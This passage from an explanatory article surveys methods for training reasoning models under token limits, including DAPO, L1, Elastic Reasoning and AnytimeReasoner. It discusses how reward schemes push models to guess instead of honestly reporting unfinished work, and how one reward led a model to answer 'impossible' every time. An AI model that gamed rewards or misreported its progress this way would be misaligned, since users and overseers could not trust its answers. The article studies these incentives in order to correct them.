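| Wrong answer | 4 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Honest "unfinished" | 2 | −0.58 | +0.30 |

Training with the usual rule discourages the honest reports as strongly as the wrong answers. The other rule encourages the reports as long as wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. Once the model gets most attempts right, the group's average rises above zero and training discourages the reports, as it should on a problem the model can solve.

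### Scoring responses that run too long

A score of zero for every cut-off response also punishes sound reasoning that was merely long. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tries two remedies. The first is to mask cut-off responses, so that training ignores them. The second is a penalty that grows as a response approaches the cap. For a response of n tokens, a cap of M and a penalty zone W tokens wide, the penalty is

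0 if n ≤ M − W

(M − W − n) / W if M − W < n ≤ M

and −1 beyond that. In the experiments, M was 20,480 and W was 4,096. A response of 16,384 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses half a point, and one that reaches the cap loses a full point.

The software adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A short wrong guess therefore earns −1, while a response that hits the cap without an answer earns −2 unless training masks that response. The gradual penalty spares long correct answers, but it gives the model another incentive to guess before the cap.

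The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes one at a time. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + masking of cut-off responses | 36% |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + only problems with both right and wrong attempts | 50% |

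The two changes to length handling contributed 9 of the 20 points. Applying the changes in a different order might have divided the gains differently, because each change builds on the ones before it.

In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) used a harsher penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first on 525 long reasoning traces, then on 1,000 GSM8K problems. In the second stage, short correct answers earned the most, wrong answers lost a point, and incomplete responses lost a further point. They tested the model with budget forcing, giving it 1 to 16 steps of 256 reasoning tokens each and adding "Wait" between steps.

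The final model was on average 9.2 percentage points more accurate than the model after the first stage and used 42 per cent fewer tokens. The share of incomplete outputs fell from 75–87 per cent to 27–37 per cent, depending on the number of steps. Much of this drop only repaired damage from the first stage, since the original model left 18–26 per cent of outputs incomplete with up to eight steps. Without budget forcing, the final model was slightly less accurate than the model after the first stage (65 against 67 per cent), but it used 669 tokens instead of 5,158. The explicit penalty therefore didn't stop this small model from running out of tokens, even on the kind of problem it had trained on.

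### Training to a stated length

Models normally follow a token target in a prompt poorly, as the s1 experiments showed. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow one. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each training problem, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. Their first version, L1-Exact, maximises

r = 1[correct] − α · |n_target − n|

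where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, n is the length of the response, and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 points, so the model still gains by going over if it needs the tokens to get the answer right.

L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit. Its reward is

r = 1[correct] · clip(α · (n_target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α, a right answer earns 0.5 exactly at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, and neither would an honest report.

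At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models were more than twice as accurate as the same base model under budget forcing, a lead of 20 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because an L1 model can plan a short solution, while budget forcing cuts a long one off in the middle. At about 720 tokens per problem, L1-Max solved 46.2 per cent of problems across four mathematics tests, compared with 41.0 per cent for a related Qwen model that doesn't produce reasoning traces. L1-Max's extra training on mathematics may explain some of that lead, but a short trace that fits its limit is evidently not always worse than no trace.

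Aggarwal and Welleck report an average length error of about 3 per cent on mathematics, but in this average, responses that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't let them offset each other, was 18 per cent, so a response meant to be 2,000 tokens long would typically miss by a few hundred. On general-knowledge questions, even the average error was 41 per cent. A developer who must not exceed a limit still needs a hard cap.

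NAVER, a South Korean technology company, used both rewards on a larger model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward, followed by about 100 with the maximum-length reward. The prompts set limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Training with separate budgets for reasoning and answer

L1 needs to know its limit in advance. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, trained models for the case in which the software ends the trace without warning. The reasoning gets t tokens and the answer, forced if necessary, gets a separate s tokens. Training maximises

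J(θ) = E[r(y)], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x; t, s)

Here π_θ is the model, x the problem, y the response produced under the two budgets, and r(y) its reward. The formula resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, but the cut-off now applies while the model generates its response. A correct answer earns full credit even if the software cut the reasoning short, so training favours traces that put useful material early and answers that make good use of an unfinished trace.

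Xu and colleagues trained their models with only one pair of budgets, 1,000 tokens each, but the models also handled other budgets. The table shows results for their 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained only on programming problems.

| Reasoning budget | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 37.3% | 17.9% |
| 2,000 tokens | 41.6% | 28.5% |
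| 4,000 tokens | 47.0% | 41.9% |
| No limit | 58.4% | 70.6% |
| Original model, no limit | 58.1% | 71.7% |

The original model scored below 10 per cent on the programming test with budgets under 4,000 tokens, even when it had separate space for the answer. Training recovered much of that loss and barely reduced performance when the model had no limit. It also cut the average length of unlimited programming responses from 17,815 tokens to 11,145. The trained model still did much worse on hard mathematics under tight limits, which is unsurprising when the problems need far more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

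A smaller model trained on mathematics needed 200 training steps, compared with 700 for L1-Exact and a further 120 for L1-Max. Without a limit, it solved 35.0 per cent of the 2024 AIME, compared with 27.1 per cent for L1-Max and 41.0 per cent for the original model from which both were trained. To find out what had improved, Xu and colleagues paired reasoning traces from the original model with answers from the trained one, and vice versa. Training had improved both the traces and the answers, but it had improved the answers more, particularly after short traces. This supports the earlier finding that some of the harm from cut-off reasoning comes from how a model answers afterwards.

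### Rewarding good answers at many cut points

A model trained this way can still place the decisive step just after the limit, because it is scored at only one point. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, score the same trace at several points. Their method, AnytimeReasoner, maximises

J = E[ Σ P_j · r(x, z_≤b_j) ]

where z_≤b_j is the trace cut at budget b_j, r is the average reward of the answers written from it, and P_j is the weight of that budget. In the experiments, the budgets were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. For each problem, the model wrote eight traces, and four short answers from each trace at each cut point.

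Suppose one trace contains enough reasoning for a correct answer by 2,000 tokens and another only by 6,000. Ordinary training gives both a reward of 1. With the four points weighted equally, AnytimeReasoner gives the early trace 1 and the late one 0.5, because the late one fails at two of them. This objective approximately rewards the area under the curve of accuracy against tokens, which should be large for a good anytime algorithm.

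The intermediate scores also help identify which part of the trace deserves credit. In the late trace, the answer becomes right between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The first 6,000 tokens receive credit for both successful cut points. Later tokens receive credit only for the last one, and the method subtracts part of that credit because the trace had already succeeded. It blends this correction with the average result of the other traces, since that average is more informative near the start.

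Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Their method beat GRPO on five tests at every reasoning budget up to 8,000 tokens, with less than 10 per cent more computation. Weighting all budgets equally worked best at small budgets, and the choice of weights mattered little at large ones.

A version that scored only the full 8,000-token trace also beat GRPO at every budget, so the many cut points explain only part of the gain. The rest comes from other parts of the method, such as training the answers separately from the reasoning.

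The researchers also prove that the score averaged over cut points can't exceed the score for the full trace, so raising the average raises the lower bound on the full-trace score. The proof assumes a model that always extracts the best answer from what it has written. Real models sometimes abandon a right answer, so a longer trace can score worse.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) builds on this method but criticises its fixed set of weights and its separate training of answers. According to the paper, the reasoning can't improve through what the model learns from answering if the two are trained separately. That objection seems too strong, because Qi and colleagues normally use one model for both tasks, so every update changes the same parameters. The criticism of fixed weights is more convincing, since a cut at 2,000 tokens tests something different on an easy problem than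 on a hard one. The 2026 method adjusts the budgets during training.

### Trained brevity and clipped output

A developer who wants 2,000-token responses could skip this training and set a cap. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested that alternative on Qwen3-4B in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. Their own method measures the model's confidence in each token relative to the rest of the response. It treats the most confident stretches as the core of the reasoning and, when a response runs too long, pushes the model to drop the rest. One version changes how tightly training ties the model to its original behaviour, and the other changes the reward.

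| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, cap of 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4% | 92.0% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, cap of 2,048 | 2,018 | 31.9% | 59.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained, first version | 1,886 | 61.0% | 88.2% | 33.3% |
| Trained, reward version | 2,026 | 62.3% | 90.2% | 30.0% |

Clipping lowered the average score across four mathematics tests by 30.5 points and cut off 93.3 per cent of responses. The trained versions wrote about as much on average but scored within 1.4 points of the untrained model with the larger cap.

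The comparison is less even than the averages suggest, because the trained versions also ran with a cap of 8,192 tokens. They could write a few hundred tokens on an easy problem and several thousand on a hard one, and on AIME they averaged more than 2,048, which the clipped model could not do. The clipped model also had no separate budget for an answer, so many of its failures were probably responses that contained no answer.

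Forcing an answer would have narrowed the gap between the trained and clipped versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, but probably not closed it. In tests by Nie and colleagues, a separate answer pass raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by about 12 points at a similar reasoning budget. The trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model lead the clipped one by about 30 points.

The untrained model's 62.4 per cent may also understate its ability. It averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME with a cap of 8,192, so the larger cap must have often cut it off too. The trained versions come within 1.4 points of a model that was itself short of tokens, and the table doesn't show how they would compare at 32,000 or 64,000 tokens.

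### When a model learns its training cap

Zavidnyi and colleagues compared models trained with ordinary token caps to the original models, at both small and large token limits. After training with a 4,000-token cap, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 percentage points higher on AIME than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. With 64,000 tokens available, the retrained model used about 5,000 on average, while the original used 27,000. All 18 training runs, on small models from three developers, showed the same reversal, which the researchers call budget internalization.

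They then trained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8,000-token cap and varied how training treated the responses that hit it.

| Treatment of cut-off responses in training | AIME with 8,000 tokens | AIME with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Score zero | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Mask them | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Add DAPO's gradual penalty | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Force an answer and score it | 7.0% | 77.2% |

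Each row after the first comes from a single training run tested on 60 problems. The margins of error are about 10 points, so the order of the three middle rows is uncertain, but all three lost far more at 64,000 tokens than chance could explain.

Masking helped in the *DAPO* experiments but not here, possibly because the token caps differed. An 8,000-token cap cuts off nearly all of the original model's AIME responses, so masking discards most of what the model could learn from its hardest problems. *DAPO* used a 20,480-token cap and a model that starts with shorter responses, so masking would discard much less.

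The model in the last row was trained with a system that always closed its trace and forced an answer, but the test apparently didn't do this in the same way, which would explain what looks like a failure at 8,000 tokens. Elastic Reasoning forces answers in both training and use, and its gains at small budgets were large. A developer who trains a model to rely on forced answers has to keep forcing them after release.

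Imitation seems riskier than reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained the model to copy its own correct responses of up to about 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy with 64,000 tokens was 83.0 per cent after training on responses that had ended naturally, but 40.4 per cent after training on responses made by cutting longer traces short and forcing an answer. Both sets contained only correct answers of similar length, but the second taught the model to stop before its reasoning was complete.

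The loss also depends on the task. Training with the 8,000-token cap lowered the GPQA-Diamond score at 64,000 tokens by 2.2 points and shortened the average response from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. The score on programming problems fell by 1.0 point, but 45 per cent of the original model's responses hit even the 64,000-token cap, which made its score easier to match. Training on the easier GSM8K problems, where few responses reach the cap, preserved much more of the model's AIME accuracy but produced a smaller gain at 8,000 tokens.

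A developer who tests a model only at the cap used in training would see the large gain but not the loss. Raising the cap later, as the online shop might do for its long disputes, could then help very little.

### Shorter reasoning with fewer checks

Models may check their work less when they have to be brief. Aggarwal and Welleck measured how often words associated with self-correction and verification appeared in L1's output, relative to its length. These words were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. A 512-token response is also an eighth as long, so it would contain about one sixteenth as many. Such words are a crude measure, and some of the checks were surely superfluous, but the model does seem to cut checking more than the rest of its reasoning.

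Zeng and colleagues found a similar danger when they trained models to copy reasoning from which software had removed the less confident parts. This training failed because the removed parts often included useful self-corrections, leaving conclusions that no longer followed from the remaining steps. In one trace they examined, two early uses of "Wait" led to useful corrections and two later ones wasted tokens, but a penalty on total length would discourage all four equally.

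Training that pushes too hard for short responses can also reduce accuracy. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) compared training budgets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The tightest gave the shortest responses but the lowest accuracy, 86.6 per cent on MATH-500 compared with 88.8 per cent for the loosest. The loss was much larger when Zeng and colleagues applied their method to a Qwen model that answers without a reasoning trace. Average accuracy fell from 71.7 to 52.1 per cent, and to 41.7 per cent under a more aggressive setting. The model's responses were already short, so training could remove little except necessary steps. Zeng and colleagues also report cases in which excessive pressure made a model repeat itself, so that responses grew longer while accuracy fell sharply.

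Nearly all these experiments used mathematics or programming problems, which contain every fact the model needs. A model that stops checking after its first plausible answer will often still be right on these problems, but it would be wrong in the refund dispute. Training models on mathematics to be brief could therefore do more harm in work like the refund dispute than these accuracy figures suggest, and developers should test the trained models on tasks where late evidence changes the answer.

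### Rewarding an honest report

None of the training methods above rewards a model for saying that it hasn't finished. L1, Elastic Reasoning and AnytimeReasoner all make better use of a limited trace, but a response such as "I had read four of seven entries" would get no more reward from them than a wrong guess.

The closest attempt is *BAGEN*'s reward for correct warnings, but that reward alone taught a model to answer "impossible" every time. Tsvilodub and colleagues reward efficient reasoning to improve abstention, but they use questions that lack necessary information. A model whose reasoning was cut off, by contrast, might be able to settle the question with another thousand tokens.

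Rewarding honest reports of unfinished work could fail in the same way. If a report gets a higher reward than the model's average attempt, training favours reporting even on problems the model could learn to solve. For a weak model at the start of training, this is true of almost every problem. Developers could begin with a model that already solves a reasonable share of the problems, or start with a small reward for reports and raise it as accuracy improves.

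Rewarding a model for reporting unfinished work only when the software has cut off its reasoning would remove the incentive to quit early. It would also give the model a new incentive to pad its reasoning until it reaches the limit, so the reward for reporting has to be smaller than the reward for finishing.

AnytimeReasoner already produces much of the data needed to train a model to admit unfinished work. It collects four answers at every cut point, which gives a rough estimate of how likely a guess at that point is to be right. A developer could let the model either answer or report that its work is unfinished at each point, and reward the report where most of the sampled answers are wrong. The model would then learn to estimate its chance of being right from the state of its reasoning.

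For agents, the software can also check whether a report is accurate. If the shop's agent lists three unread tracking entries, the software can compare the list with the log, so a reward could depend on the list's accuracy and not just on the admission. The report would need its own reserved tokens, like the answer in Elastic Reasoning. Otherwise it would use tokens the agent needs for its work, and training that scores only the work would soon teach the agent to leave the report out.
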